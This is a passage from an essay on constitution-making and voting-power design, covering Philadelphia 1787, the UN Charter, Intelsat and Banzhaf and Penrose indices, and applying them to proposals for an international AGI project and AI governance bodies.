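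The Philadelphia delegates agreed at the start to keep their debates secret. Madison explained decades later that delegates who had taken public positions would have felt bound to keep them, while secrecy let them change their minds. But secrecy also makes bargaining easier, because nobody has to present a demand as good for the whole country. Elster finds both effects in Madison's notes, which record fine reasoning as well as hard bargaining.

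The French assembly of 1789 debated in front of spectators, and every speaker appealed to the public interest. Radical deputies insisted on roll-call votes, which allowed them to circulate the names of their opponents in Paris. Elster believes that fear of these lists did much to defeat the proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. In a later chapter, *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, he adds that he has never come across a French deputy who changed his mind in public, though he may have missed some in a record of more than twenty thousand pages.

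Publicity explains at most part of the contrast. Philadelphia had 55 delegates, while the French assembly had roughly 1,200 deputies and met with royal troops and angry crowds close by. Most of the French speeches were also written in advance, so speakers addressed the galleries and the newspapers more than one another. Publicity had some benefits too. Elster suggests that the deputies who abolished feudal privileges on the night of 4 August 1789 might not have made such a complete break with the past behind closed doors.

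Secrecy had its own drawbacks in Philadelphia. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut, who held federal debt but no state debt, argued that the new government should take over only federal debts. Elster thinks a public audience might have shamed him into including the states' debts. The slave states threatened to leave unless the constitution protected slavery, and the public learned the terms only when the text was finished.

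Elster therefore recommends that committees meet in private and the full assembly debate in public. He thinks the Spanish constitution of 1978 came closest to the right balance. He would also have a special assembly draft the text instead of a sitting legislature, set it a deadline so that nobody can win by stalling, and keep it away from large cities.

### Philadelphia, San Francisco and Brussels

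Madison reached Philadelphia in early May 1787, weeks before the convention had a quorum. While they waited, the Virginia delegates agreed on fifteen resolutions, which their governor, Edmund Randolph, presented on 29 May, the third day of sittings. This Virginia Plan called for a national legislature, executive and courts, which went far beyond revising the Articles of Confederation. Delegates spent the next two weeks going through it resolution by resolution. The small states did not offer a rival until 15 June. Their New Jersey Plan kept the structure of the Articles and added some powers, and the convention rejected it four days later. By then the delegates had largely settled on having a national government, and most were arguing about what kind.

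Two of New York's three delegates went home in July, complaining that the convention had exceeded its instructions. Congress sent the finished text to the states without endorsing or condemning it. The Virginians had set the agenda but did not get everything they wanted. They lost proportional representation in the Senate, Madison lost a national veto over state laws that he had thought essential, and Randolph refused to sign the Constitution.

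The conveners kept much tighter control of the United Nations Charter. Officials settled most of it before the San Francisco conference. Van der Merwe and Hadshar conclude, from what they call a rough 20-hour study, that the United States and Britain did most of the work and the other great powers contributed very little. American accounts give the United States nearly all the credit. According to a 2020 study by the historian Andrew Ehrhardt, which van der Merwe and Hadshar rely on, British officials were happy to let the Americans take the credit because they wanted to keep American opinion in favor of the Charter.

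That worry about American opinion was a downstream constraint. To avoid a repeat of the Senate's vote against the League, Roosevelt and Truman gave leading Republicans, above all Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a part in the negotiations. In late 1944 the State Department also sent out more than 1.25 million copies of the Dumbarton Oaks outline to win support for a text that officials had already written.

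At San Francisco the smaller countries could propose amendments, but the great powers could veto them. American intelligence was reading other delegations' cables. The State Department invited 42 private organisations, leaving out isolationists and supporters of world government. These groups won a mention of education in the Charter, a commission on human rights, and Article 71, which allows the UN to consult non-governmental organisations. They won no changes on security, the Security Council veto or the trusteeship of colonies. Van der Merwe and Hadshar call these victories modest, which is fair for 1945, but the human rights commission went on to draft the Universal Declaration of 1948.

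The European Convention of 2002 and 2003 was more open than either of these. The governments of the European Union convened it, and most of its 105 members came from national parliaments or the European Parliament. They debated in public and posted their documents online. The governments had asked for a set of options, or for recommendations where the members agreed, but the chairman, the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted a single complete text and got one. Like the Philadelphia delegates, the members produced more than their conveners had requested, but the European governments kept the final decision on the text.

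The praesidium, a steering group of about a dozen that met in private, held most of the drafting power. It wrote the draft articles and decided which members' amendments to accept, and Giscard avoided formal votes. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, cite two studies that found agenda-setting power in both the praesidium and the subcommittees. They infer that a representative assembly may still write an unrepresentative text if its committees are biased. The governments then spent another year on the draft, arguing mostly about voting rules, and signed a version that French and Dutch voters rejected.

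### Evidence from many constitutions

These histories cannot show whether the drafting process affects what happens afterward, because the foundings differed in too many other ways. A few researchers have instead looked for patterns across large numbers of national constitutions.

Ginsburg and colleagues collected information on how countries adopted 460 of the 806 national constitutions written between 1789 and 2005. They used it to test Elster's advice to keep legislatures out of the drafting, which assumes that a legislature will give itself too much power. They scored each text from 0 to 1 according to how many of 21 powers it gave to the legislature. Texts written by legislatures averaged 0.37 and those written by special assemblies 0.38, so legislatures showed no sign of favouring themselves. Where the executive dominated the process, the average was 0.30.

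The gap between executives and other drafters is the more relevant result for AI, since presidents and ministers negotiate treaties. It suggests that an AI authority designed by executives would give parliaments little power. The evidence is only a correlation, though, because a country whose parliament is already weak may both leave the drafting to its president and write a weak parliament into the text.

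The same problem affects their finding on referendums. Constitutions that voters approved contain more rights of almost every kind, but leaders who want a democratic country may choose both to hold a referendum and to include more rights.

Whether mass participation helps is more disputed. In *When Talk Trumps Text*, Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015) studied 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. They coded how far citizens took part in drafting, debate and ratification, and compared this with later levels of democracy. Countries with more participation became more democratic, and participation in drafting had by far the largest effect. They conclude that a referendum at the end is unlikely to make up for excluding the public at the beginning.

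Case studies are less encouraging. Ginsburg and colleagues report research finding that Ugandans who took part in their country's wide public consultation were no more likely than others to support the constitution, though they did become more attached to democratic principles. In Thailand, a coup ended the participatory constitution of 1997 in 2006, and few people defended it.

Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, also object to how Eisenstadt and colleagues measure participation. In the book that followed their article, Eisenstadt and colleagues count the earliest stage as "popular" if voters freely elected the drafters, even when those drafters were party politicians who consulted no one, as in Sweden in 1974 and the Czech Republic. On this view, some of the benefit credited to citizens may come from elected elites.

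Their own study covers 131 constitutions that countries adopted under democracy between 1900 and 2015, or adopted under dictatorship and then mostly used under democracy. They ask whether at least two independent parties or groups had to agree before the text could pass. They then use a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change over time so that fixed differences between them do not distort the result. The outcome is an index of liberal democracy, from 0 to 1, that measures civil liberties, independent courts and checks on the executive.

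| Who could pass the text | Average, ten years before | Average, ten years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more groups had to agree | 0.234 | 0.504 | +0.270 |
| One group could decide alone | 0.213 | 0.319 | +0.106 |

Both groups of countries improved, which is unsurprising because many were leaving dictatorship at the time, but those where rival parties had to agree improved by 0.164 more. That extra gain shrinks to about 0.10 when Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer control for the age of the democracy, the period and population size. Adding income per person cuts it to 0.077, which is only weakly significant. The extra gain also fades after four to six years. Neither public consultation nor referendums had a consistent effect.

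The design assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path if they had drafted their constitutions in the same way, which nobody can check. Parties have to agree when power is already divided among them, and that division may protect democracy however the constitution is drafted. The fading effect is consistent with this explanation, since the balance between the parties shifts over time.

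The two research teams disagree less than they seem to. Both find that who writes the text matters more than a final popular vote, and an elected assembly of rival parties would do well by either team's measure. Neither studied unions of states, and how democratic a country became is an imperfect guide to whether an international authority would work. For AI, the findings support at most a presumption in favour of including rivals in the drafting.

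### Iceland and Chile

Ginsburg and colleagues describe Elster's later view of the public's role as hourglass-shaped. Many people contribute at the start and many ratify at the end, while a small group drafts the text in secret in between. Iceland and Chile both opened the drafting stage to the public.

Iceland began work on a new constitution after its banks collapsed in 2008. In November 2010 about 950 people, most of them picked at random, spent a day discussing what it should contain. Voters then elected 25 drafters from more than 500 candidates, and members of parliament could not stand. The Supreme Court annulled the election over technical faults, so parliament appointed the winners to a council. Over four months in 2011 the council posted successive drafts online, received thousands of comments and unanimously agreed on a text. Two thirds of voters backed it in a non-binding referendum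 in October 2012. Parliament never held a final vote on it, and the parties that won the election of April 2013 had little interest in the project.

Elster's worries about public drafting did not come true here, since the council members evidently managed to compromise with people watching. The project failed at the next stage. Parliament had to adopt the text and a newly elected parliament had to confirm it, but the parties had not written it and some disliked it.

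Chile's convention had a firmer mandate. After mass protests in 2019, 78 per cent of voters chose to replace the Pinochet dictatorship's 1980 constitution. Voters then elected a convention of 155 members, with almost equal numbers of men and women, 17 seats for Indigenous peoples and many independents. Citizens could put a proposal before the convention by gathering 15,000 signatures. Each article needed two thirds of the votes, but the right had won fewer than a third of the seats, so the other members could pass articles without its support. In September 2022, with voting compulsory, 62 per cent of voters rejected the draft.

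Chile's next attempt suggests that openness was not to blame for the first rejection. In 2023 a commission of experts appointed by Congress wrote a first draft, and an elected council in which the right had a large majority rewrote parts of it. About 56 per cent of voters rejected that text too. In both attempts, one political side could write the text without the other's support.

Counting groups is therefore a crude way to measure agreement, because the left-wing parties and independents of 2022 were several groups that had to agree among themselves. The journal version of the study, Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer's *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy* (2021), states the condition more precisely, as an agreement among elites "with distinct bases of social support". Chile did not meet that condition in either year.

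### Who would draft for AI

In MacAskill's plan for an AI convention, the United States government would impose both the upstream and downstream constraints. The Philadelphia delegates could defy Congress because it was weak, but delegates to an AI convention would face the world's strongest state at the height of its power.

West Germany in 1948 and 1949 is a closer parallel. The American, British and French occupiers convened the drafters and told them to leave most powers to the German states. The drafters resisted some of these instructions by warning that a very decentralised Germany would be vulnerable to the Communists, by exploiting disagreements among the Allies, and by using Britain's wish to stop paying for the occupation. Delegates to an AI convention might similarly exploit disagreements between the American government and the companies that own the models, or between American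 agencies. They would need their own text from the first day, especially if they had only a month. The New Jersey Plan came after delegates had already spent two weeks working on the Virginia Plan.

Companies can also set the agenda. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), model evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

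This would have been an ordinary federal law, but it would have settled a constitutional sort of question about who may stop a company from releasing a model. Companies often draft bills for legislators, and a developer knows things about its models that congressional staff do not. But people with a stake in the rules tend to write rules that suit them, as Elster saw in Ellsworth's debts, and in private they feel less need to disguise their self-interest. Publicity helped in this case, but it came from a leak. The Virginians also had a stake in their plan, but they presented it to delegates from rival states who could amend it line by line.

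Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). Its members would be 100 Americans chosen at random for two-year terms. After three months of training, they would select three "constitutions", meaning written principles for training models. A developer would have to train its models on one of the three to be eligible for federal contracts covered by the rule. Other developers could ignore the Council, but Frazier expects few to give up the federal business.

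AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures would submit the texts, and the Council would draft nothing itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would vet the texts, help prepare the training, and recommend a review if models became more capable. Frazier wants to avoid a repeat of Facebook's experiment in letting users vote on its policies, which failed because too few voted. A small group with time to study the subject is a sensible answer to low turnout.

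The Council would miss the drafting stage, which is where Eisenstadt and colleagues found that participation matters most. The European Convention also suggests that much of the power would lie with whoever prepares the options, in this case the companies and the federal centre. Later Councils could reduce these problems somewhat by amending the texts they inherited. Unlike Iceland's drafters, the Council would not need a legislature to approve its choices, but it would still depend on a procurement rule that the government could repeal.

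AI itself could do some of the drafting. *Should AI Write Your Constitution?* (Albert and Frazier, 2025) argues that constitution-making consists of separate steps, so someone who objects to AI writing a constitution could still accept its help with some of them. Past cases suggest where it would be useful. Citizens sent 64,000 proposals to Brazil's assembly of 1987 and 1988, more than any committee could read with care, and a model could sort and summarise them. Kenya's process involved more than 600 delegates and two bodies that each produced drafts, and the text had inconsistencies that software could flag. Small countries could use AI to analyse a great power's draft overnight, which would have been valuable at the 1945 San Francisco conference.

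Helping people to agree is a harder task for AI. Frazier points to the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system that helps large groups find statements they can all accept. But finding such a statement achieves less than striking a bargain in which each side gives something up. Elster advises keeping experts to a minimum, because lawyers tend to resist the deliberately vague wording that a compromise may need. An AI system told to remove every ambiguity could undo an agreement by removing that wording. A convention about AI would face a further difficulty, because the best drafting assistants would come from the companies that the text was supposed to govern.

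## How votes and vetoes are divided among unequal members

Delegates tend to fight hardest over the article that divides the votes, whoever drafts the text. At Philadelphia this fight lasted until mid-July and nearly ended the convention. Under the Articles of Confederation each state had one vote in Congress, so Delaware counted for as much as Virginia, which had about thirteen times as many people. The Virginia Plan would have given the large states more seats in both chambers of a new legislature. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate hostile to the plan, told his state's legislature in *Genuine Information* that the Senate was to have 28 members, with five from Virginia, four each from Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, two each from five middling states and one each from the five smallest. Delaware's share of the votes would have fallen from one in 13 in Congress to one in 28 in the new Senate.

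On 27 June Martin told the convention that Virginia, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania would hold 42 of 90 votes, which he called "a system of slavery for ten States" (Concordia University Irvine, *Wednesday, June 27, 1787*). The next day, according to Madison's notes in *Records of the Federal Convention*, he argued that if large and small states had the same interests, an equal vote could not hurt the large ones, and if their interests differed, an unequal vote would endanger the small ones. Madison answered that the three large states had no reason to combine, since one depended on fish, another on flour and the third on tobacco, and that strong neighbours were more likely to become rivals than allies.

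On 2 July the convention split five states to five, with Georgia's delegates divided, on whether each state should have an equal vote in the Senate. A committee of one delegate from each state then proposed that seats in the House of Representatives follow population (counting three fifths of enslaved people), that each state have an equal vote in the Senate, and that money bills start in the House. In a speech reproduced by the Quill Project, James Wilson of Pennsylvania protested that the delegations opposed to equality represented two thirds of the people. Two days later the convention accepted the proposal by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided. The five states in favor had about a third of the population.

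The small states could win because the convention voted by states, one vote each. Some Pennsylvanians had wanted to refuse them an equal vote, but the Virginians talked them out of it before the debates began.

As Madison predicted, the three large states never formed a bloc, and Congress soon divided between North and South instead. But the settlement survived, and every federal law still needs a majority in the House, where seats are divided roughly by population, and in the Senate, where states are represented equally.

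### Why weight is not power

Martin expected each state's delegation to the House to vote as a bloc, and he objected that Virginia, with ten seats, would then have more than ten times the power of Delaware, with one. Riker later called this argument "the first power index". The unsigned note *Martin Voting Power Index* checks it by modern methods and finds that each state's share of power would have been close to its share of seats. Martin's example was wrong, but he was right that a member's share of power can differ from its share of votes.

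The standard example is Luxembourg in the European Economic Community. From 1958 to 1972 the Council of Ministers, which had one minister from each government, gave four votes each to France, Germany and Italy, two each to Belgium and the Netherlands, and one to Luxembourg. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

Luxembourg's one vote could make a difference only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour. But the others had either four or two votes each, so their total was always even and Luxembourg could never change the result. If they cast 10 votes, Luxembourg could only raise the total to 11 and the proposal still failed. If they cast 12, it passed without Luxembourg.

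The Banzhaf index quantifies this kind of reasoning. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace the idea to the British scientist Lionel Penrose in 1946 and, independently, to the American lawyer John Banzhaf in 1965. The calculation for one member lists every way the other members could vote and counts the cases in which that member's vote would change the result. Dividing this count by the total number of ways the others could vote gives the member's absolute power, the chance of being decisive if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. Dividing the same count by the sum of all the members' counts gives the Banzhaf index, the member's share of the total power.

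With six members, the other five can vote in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 ways.

| Member, 1958 | Votes | Share of votes | Decisive cases out of 32 | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% |

When the Council acted without a Commission proposal, the treaty also required at least four states to vote in favour. France, Germany and Italy together had the 12 votes needed, but a fourth state still had to join them. Luxembourg's vote was therefore decisive when those three were the only others in favour, which is one of the 32 ways the other five states could vote. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) makes this point in response to textbooks, which usually describe Luxembourg as powerless without specifying the voting rule.

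The same paper also questions the coin-toss assumption. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had worked together closely since the war. If they had settled their position by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes together, Luxembourg's absolute power would have risen from zero to 3/16, and Belgium and the Netherlands would each have kept their 3/16. Luxembourg's negotiators may not have noticed that its vote could never change the result if members voted independently, or they may have expected to vote with their neighbours.

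The weights mattered little in practice for years. Every member had a veto until the end of 1965. France boycotted the Council that year, and the Luxembourg Compromise of January 1966 ended the boycott with an understanding that talks would continue whenever a member's vital interests were at stake. Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) describe this as a veto for every member that lasted until the mid-1980s. The veto weakened gradually. *Voting in the Council of Ministers of the European Communities* (Deniau 1984) stresses the importance of a majority decision of 18 May 1982, when other governments outvoted Britain on farm prices. In 1986 the Council reported 40 laws adopted by qualified majority, triple the 1985 figure.

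The index can also mislead when used to compare different rules. In a committee of three equals, each member has a third of the power under both simple majority and unanimity. But each is decisive half the time under simple majority and only a quarter of the time under unanimity, because either of the other two may already have blocked the proposal. Felsenthal and Machover recommend this absolute measure for such comparisons. They also take up the sociologist James Coleman's 1971 distinction between the power to prevent action, which a veto gives a member a great deal of, and the power to start it, which a veto doesn't give.

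### Penrose's square-root rule

Penrose concluded that a country's voting power in a world assembly should grow with the square root of its population if every citizen is to have equal influence.

The first step is to work out how much influence a citizen has in a national vote. Suppose a country has an odd number of voters, *N* = 2*j* + 1, who each vote yes or no by tossing a coin. One voter decides the outcome only if the other 2*j* split evenly. Of the 2^(2*j*) ways those others can vote, (2*j*)!/(*j*! × *j*!) are even splits. The chance of an even split is 1/2 with two other voters and 3/8 with four. For large *N* it is approximately √(2/(π*N*)), so a voter among 101 has about an 8 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, and a voter among 10,001 has about a 0.8 per cent chance. Multiplying the number of voters by a hundred therefore reduces each voter's influence only to about a tenth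 of what it was.

A citizen's chance of deciding the final outcome is the chance of deciding the country's position multiplied by the chance that the country's vote decides in the common council. The first chance shrinks as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the country's population, so the second has to grow as √*N* to give every citizen the same chance overall. Germany has about 123 times as many people as Luxembourg, so by this rule it should have about eleven times the voting power.

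The third step is to find votes that produce this power, because weight and power can differ, as they did in 1958. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, give each country a weight proportional to the square root of its population, then adjust the threshold for passing a decision until each country's power matches its weight. For the 27 states that made up the European Union before Croatia joined, the match is almost exact when the threshold is 61.5 per cent of the total weight. For a union of *M* members, they propose a rule-of-thumb threshold of 1/2 + 1/√(π*M*), which falls towards one half as the union grows.

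They also explain how counting whole populations can let a minority outvote a majority. If 30 million Italians favour a measure, while 29 million Italians and all 43 million Spaniards oppose it, Italy's minister votes yes on behalf of all 59 million Italians. With Malta's support, the 30 million in favour can then outvote the 72 million opposed.

This argument depends on treating citizens' votes as independent coin tosses. If the citizens of each country all thought alike, a minister would speak for the whole population, and votes in proportion to population would be fair. Życzkowski and Słomczyński reply that no one has a good model of how opinions cluster, and that the clustering changes over time, so a lasting rule should assume none. Petróczy and Csató (2026) disagree in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, where they compare power with population shares, citing a model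 in which people within a country resemble one another more than they resemble foreigners. The fair rule for a body governing AI would depend on whether opinion about AI differs more between countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, than within them, which nobody knows.

The European Union instead counts both states and population in a single chamber. Since November 2014, a qualified majority in the Council has required 55 per cent of the member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. A minority that blocks a measure on the population test must include at least four states, because otherwise Germany, France and Italy, with nearly half of the population, could do it by themselves. The American settlement of 1787 also used both counts, but in separate chambers.

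Życzkowski and Słomczyński complain that the population test helps the largest states and the test based on the number of states helps the smallest, at the expense of those in between. *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008) likewise reports that both this rule and the one before it depart strongly from the square-root distribution. It would be hard to change the rule without favouring some states. In 2023 a Franco-German working group suggested 60 per cent for both tests, but Petróczy and Csató calculate that this would strongly favour small countries, because a measure would need the support of 17 states. It would also make decisions harder, since the share of possible combinations of states that can pass a measure, now about 13 per cent, would fall substantially.

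### The veto in the Security Council

The United Nations gave its strongest members a veto, which is simpler than giving them extra votes. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think this was close to inevitable. The US Congress would not have accepted a Charter without a veto, and once the United States had one, the Soviet Union had to have one too. Stalin demanded it at Yalta. The planners also expected the Council to command substantial armed forces, and no great power wanted a majority of other members to be able to send troops against it or its friends. When small countries objected at San Francisco, Senator Tom Connally, one of the American delegates, tore up a copy of the draft in front of them to show what would happen if they struck out the veto.

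The choice of veto holders depended more on chance. France owed its place largely to Churchill, who wanted another European power to balance the United States, and the French needed persuading to accept it.

The UN Security Council now has 15 members, and a resolution needs nine votes with none of the five permanent members against. The Banzhaf method measures a member's power by how often its vote decides the outcome. If no member abstains, a permanent member is decisive in 848 of the 16,384 ways the others can vote and an elected member in 84, so by this measure the veto multiplies a country's power by about ten. Even so, a permanent member is decisive in only about 5 per cent of cases. If every member voted at random, with yes and no equally likely, fewer than 3 per cent of resolutions would pass, against 13 per cent in the Council of the European Union.

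The Charter exempts "procedural matters" from the veto but does not define them. In June 1945 the four sponsoring governments declared that the question of whether a matter was procedural was itself open to veto, so a permanent member could first veto the claim that a matter was procedural and then veto the matter. The Soviet Union cast the first veto in February 1946, over the wording of a resolution on British and French troops in Syria and Lebanon. That August it vetoed membership applications from Ireland, Portugal and Transjordan, which had little to do with the use of military force.

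van der Merwe and Hadshar see these early habits as a turning point at least as important as the Charter's text, though they concede that the Cold War probably made them likely. They write that the United States joined in within a couple of years. In fact it cast its first veto in 1970, because until then it could usually find enough votes to defeat a proposal without one. Practice also narrowed the veto in one respect. The Charter asks for the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but from early on the Council treated an abstention as no obstacle, which allows a great power to let a resolution through without endorsing it.

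### Intelsat in 1964

Intelsat gave the United States a majority of the votes but included a safeguard for the other members. Votes were based on each country's expected use of the satellites, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted very long-distance domestic calls, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States had kept the negotiations out of the United Nations partly because it expected poorer countries there to insist on one vote per country.

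The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives COMSAT, the American signatory, 61.0 of 100 votes. Forethought gives 60.1, which looks like a transposition of two digits. New members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, reducing existing members' shares in proportion. If they took the full 17 per cent, COMSAT's share would fall from 61.0 to about 50.6, close to the minimum of 50.5 that Forethought reports, whereas a starting share of 60.1 would fall below half.

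The governing committee was to seek unanimity. If members could not agree, a majority of the votes cast was enough, so COMSAT could win any ordinary vote alone. But on fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and charges, a decision needed the votes of COMSAT, the largest member, plus at least 12.5 more. After sixty days without agreement, the number of additional votes needed on some of these matters fell to 8.5.

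The numbers look carefully chosen. Canada had 3.75 votes, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, a total of exactly 8.5. The Europeans could therefore delay an American plan for two months but could not block it permanently if those three countries agreed to it. Britain, the largest ally, had 8.4 votes, so it could not give an American proposal enough votes by itself. The quorum used the same figure of 8.5, so the three countries could keep a meeting valid even if every European member stayed away.

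This balance shifted as soon as newcomers joined, because the agreement reduced existing members' votes but left the thresholds unchanged. Once newcomers held their full 17 per cent, the Canadian, Australian and Japanese votes would have added up to about 7.1, too few to carry a decision with the United States. Even a small change in membership could therefore give other countries a say they had lacked under the original arrangement.

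Forethought reports that the committee made most decisions unanimously. The voting rule could still have influenced those decisions, since people who know how a vote would end often settle beforehand. The allies accepted the terms because they could not build a rival system and because the United States had promised a renegotiation. That renegotiation cut the US share in 1973.

### Intelsat for AGI in numbers

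Forethought's proposed AGI project would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity and the eight other founding members a combined 15 per cent. Countries outside the project that stop frontier training would share another 10 per cent, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies that buy shares would get no votes.

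Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. The Banzhaf index therefore gives it 100 per cent of the voting power and the other members none, which puts them in the same position as Luxembourg. They might still persuade the United States, but they could not outvote it.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the system, what values developers may train into it, when to deploy it and when to release its weights. Forethought's summary adds that two thirds of the founders, or six of nine, must also agree. The draft treaty in the same note's appendix omits this second condition, which matters because neither text says what total the two thirds of votes is measured against.

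| What counts as the total | US share | What the US needs to reach two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' votes only (67) | 77.6% | Nobody |
| Founders and the 10 reserved for outside countries (77) | 67.5% | Nobody |
| All equity, sold to countries that vote (100) | 52% | 14.7 points from any other countries |
| All equity, before anyone but the founders can vote (100) | 52% | Nearly all the other founders |

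If the total includes only votes that members can cast, the United States starts with more than two thirds of the votes and can make every major decision alone. Under the draft treaty, it could even amend the treaty alone. It would lose this position only after countries other than the founders held more than 11 points of voting shares, which would never happen if companies bought all 23 points on sale.

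If the total is all the equity, including unsold shares, the United States has a veto but cannot reach two thirds without help. The nine founders together hold 67 per cent, a third of a point more than they need, so almost any one of them could block a decision. New Zealand might be the exception, because if the eight allies divided their 15 points by population, it would hold about 0.2 and the others could pass anything without it. The same treaty wording could therefore produce American control or something near unanimity, depending on whether the total includes unsold shares.

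The requirement for six founders removes most of this uncertainty. However the equity is counted, the United States would need five of its eight allies. Four of them (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share intelligence with it, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the supply of chips. Either group could therefore block a major decision. If the United States has enough equity votes on its own, only the number of founders matters. Its vote is then decisive in 93 of the 256 ways the other founders could vote, and each ally's vote in 35. That gives the United States a Banzhaf index of about 25 per cent and each ally about 9 per cent, whatever the ally's size. The six-founder requirement should be written into the treaty.

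Members would probably argue over which decisions count as "major", as Security Council members did over which were "procedural". The draft treaty lists the major decisions but doesn't say who settles doubtful cases. If members settled them by ordinary vote, the United States would decide which of its own decisions needed other members' consent.

The effect of deadlock would also depend on the question. If the members cannot agree to deploy a model, they do not deploy it, which is probably safer. But they also need two thirds to enforce the agreement or to declare that a country has broken its terms, so a blocked vote on those questions protects the violator. Intelsat's sixty-day rule eased deadlocks by lowering the threshold. In an AI project, one might want a lower threshold for stopping something than for starting it, and a threshold for deployment that does not fall however long the members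 argue.

The American share looks large beside other ways of dividing votes among the same nine countries.

| Basis for the founders' votes | US share |
|---|---|
| Forethought's equity split | about 78% |
| Population | about 45% |
| Square root of population (Penrose) | about 26% |
| One country, one vote | 11% |

Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of the proposal posted for discussion, accepts in a footnote that the equity split underrepresents most of humanity, but argues that the United States would probably not agree to less than 52 per cent. The author also writes in a footnote of having become more hesitant about the whole project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

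The allies may be able to get more than 15 points. In 1964 they could not credibly threaten to launch their own satellites. Today the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines and on South Korean and Japanese chip suppliers that it could not quickly replace. Forethought suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington, as the Europeans did before the Intelsat talks. They might best use their leverage to secure the headcount rule and a clear list of major decisions, because a few more points of equity would not let them change the outcome of ordinary votes as long as the United States kept its majority.

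### Fixed votes and populations that can grow quickly

A founding agreement must also settle whether votes change as members' relative sizes change. The US Constitution of 1787 provides for House seats to be reallocated after a census every ten years, but gives each state two senators regardless of population. The largest state had about thirteen times as many people as the smallest in 1790, and California now has about 68 times as many as Wyoming. In the European Union, the Council's majority test uses population figures directly, so governments no longer negotiate a new table of weights at every enlargement.

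Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for fixed votes in an AGI project, assuming the project might become a world government. It suggests that populations could grow very quickly after AGI, through artificial wombs and robots that raise children, or through digital people (software that counts as citizens). If votes were allocated by population, the country whose population grew fastest could take control. The paper also rejects one vote per country, because that would give people in each of about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times the voting power of an American.

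Voting rules designed for populations that change over generations offer little protection when a population can multiply in weeks. New Zealand has about 5 million of the nine founders' 766 million people. If votes were proportional to population and New Zealand alone began doubling its population every month, it would hold a majority of the votes in the eighth month. Under Penrose's rule, a country must quadruple its population to double its weight, but New Zealand would still have a majority in the tenth month.

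But fixing the votes has a drawback, which Forethought acknowledges. A division that matches population at signing may later be far out of proportion, and people born or created after signing would have no way to correct it. The problem would be worse if digital people turned out to have interests that matter, since the treaty would have denied them representation in advance.

Intelsat's voting rules suggest a compromise. Voting shares could change as countries joined, but the cap on newcomers' votes limited how much share the original members could lose. An AGI treaty could likewise tie votes to human population, limit how much any member's share could change in a year, and leave the treatment of digital people to a later negotiation. The limit would give other members time to react to a sudden change, but they would still have to decide whom to count. The delegates to the US Constitutional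 Convention of 1787 faced that question and chose to count enslaved people towards their owners' representation.

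## Which powers members hand over

How much a member's vote matters depends on what the common body can do. In 1787 the Americans founded a general government in a single step, with its own taxes, courts and army. The six European governments that signed the 1951 coal and steel treaty kept those powers and pooled control of only the two industries. Nearly every proposal for an AI authority follows the European approach and would create a common body for one technology, leaving the rest of government alone.

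### The list of 1787

The Virginia Plan would have let the national legislature act wherever the separate states were "incompetent", without listing its powers. The convention accepted a version of this formula in July. In August the Committee of Detail, five delegates who turned the resolutions into a draft constitution, replaced it with a list of subjects. The final list has eighteen clauses and includes Congress's powers to tax, borrow, regulate foreign and interstate trade, coin money, run a post office, grant patents, create courts, declare war, and raise an army and a navy.

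Congress already had many of these powers under the Articles of Confederation, including the power to declare war, make treaties and run the postal service. Madison wrote in the *Federalist* that the Constitution mostly strengthened existing powers, though he admitted that the power over trade was new. The larger change was that federal laws now applied to individuals. Hamilton thought the "great and radical vice" of the Articles was that Congress made laws for states and not for individuals. From the summer of 1789, federal officers collected import duties directly from merchants, so a state that disliked the tax could not withhold the money.

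The delegates barred Congress from taxing exports and let it fund an army for only two years at a time. But the last clause of the list of powers allowed any law "necessary and proper" for using the others. In 1819 the Supreme Court relied on that clause to uphold a national bank, which the list does not mention. In 1942 it held that the power over interstate trade covered wheat that an Ohio farmer had grown mainly for use on his own farm. The wording of the trade clause had not changed. A list of powers restrains a government less than it seems to when the government's own judges interpret it. A list for an AI institution could be stretched even more easily, because "frontier AI" is a vaguer term than "commerce".

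### The High Authority

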